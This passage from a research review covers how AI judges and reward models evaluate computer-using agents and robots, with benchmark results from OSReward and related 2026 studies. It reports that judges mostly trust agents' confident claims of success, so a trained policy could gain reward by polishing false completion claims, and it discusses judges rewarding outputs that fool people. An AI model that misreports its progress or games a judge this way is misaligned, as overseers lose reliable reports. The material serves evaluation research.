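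The researchers used the scores to build pairs of better and worse trajectories and tested other AI judges and reward models on them. Their accuracy fell sharply on long trajectories. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs and agreed strongly with each other, with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task. This shows that people can agree on which trajectory is better, but not that the AI judges identified it correctly.

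In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with careful human verdicts. They collected 1,019 recordings of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers, some 100 steps long. Three people independently read each recording in full, including every screenshot, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. Labelling took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per recording.

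The researchers then gave the recordings to 27 AI models. They also made a hard set of 284 recordings, mostly ones that had divided the human readers. The table shows some of the results, along with those of OS-Shepherd-35B, a cheaper judge that the researchers trained.

| Judge | Accuracy, all recordings | Accuracy, hard set | Failures caught, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
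| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.9% | 54.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 31.1% | 1.5% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 62.7% | 60.1% |
| Always answering "failed" | 57% | 70% | 100% |

On the hard set, the best judge was no more accurate than someone who called every attempt a failure, although it did recognise most of the successes. In about two thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task as complete.

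The judges made this mistake because they relied on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions reduced accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed it by less than half a point. A failed attempt that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore likely to pass. A policy trained against such a judge could earn more reward by improving its closing claims than by finishing more tasks.

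Adding judges hardly helped, because the strong ones tended to fail on the same recordings. A majority vote of three beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point. Judges were also inconsistent. With some randomness in its output, a judge changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts when it was given the same recordings again.

Claude Opus 4.8 also cost about $100 to judge the full set once, which is too expensive for training runs that need millions of verdicts. OS-Shepherd costs 30 to 60 times less than the leading judges. Sun and colleagues trained it on nearly 100,000 examples on which strong AI judges had agreed. Requiring agreement removes many random errors but not the errors the judges share, so the researchers added a second stage of training aimed at false claims of success.

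AI judges of robots are also too generous. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models on videos of real robots that human evaluators had ranked. The models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the evaluators 72% to 77% of the time on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% of the time on tool-use tasks. Guessing would give 50%. In another video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models still gave it high rewards.

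Tian and colleagues blame a lack of bad examples. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful attempts, partly because failures can damage equipment and partly because researchers throw them away. Showing one of the models videos of real failures before it judged new attempts brought its rankings closer to people's. This improvement is fairly easy to make, but it requires people to recognise and keep the failures.

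Asking agents for more detailed records might not make AI judges more reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers 4,551 AI judgments on tasks about compliance with rules, where the evidence of any violation was always visible. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some judges to confidently reject correct work, though they did not make the judges miss more violations.

### What AI judges inherit from people

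Researchers usually measure an AI judge by how often it matches human labels, which can favour the worse judge. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect judge then scores 90%, while a judge that reproduces every label, including the mistakes, scores 100%. A developer choosing by score would pick the second judge, and a policy trained against it would earn reward for outputs that fool people.

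The danger is smaller if the labels are better than the quick judgments they replace. A test set needs only about a thousand labels, so people can spend 47 minutes on each, whereas labelling 100,000 recordings with the same care would take almost 80,000 hours. The strongest argument for AI judges is therefore that people can use a few slow judgments to hold a very large number of fast automatic ones to a higher standard than hurried raters could meet.

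Even careful labels have limits. The readers for *OSReward* disagreed about many of the hard recordings, and two reviewers settled the final verdicts on those through discussion. Video of a robot also hides force and speed, so an AI judge that sees only the video can't take them into account, however closely it matches the human labels.
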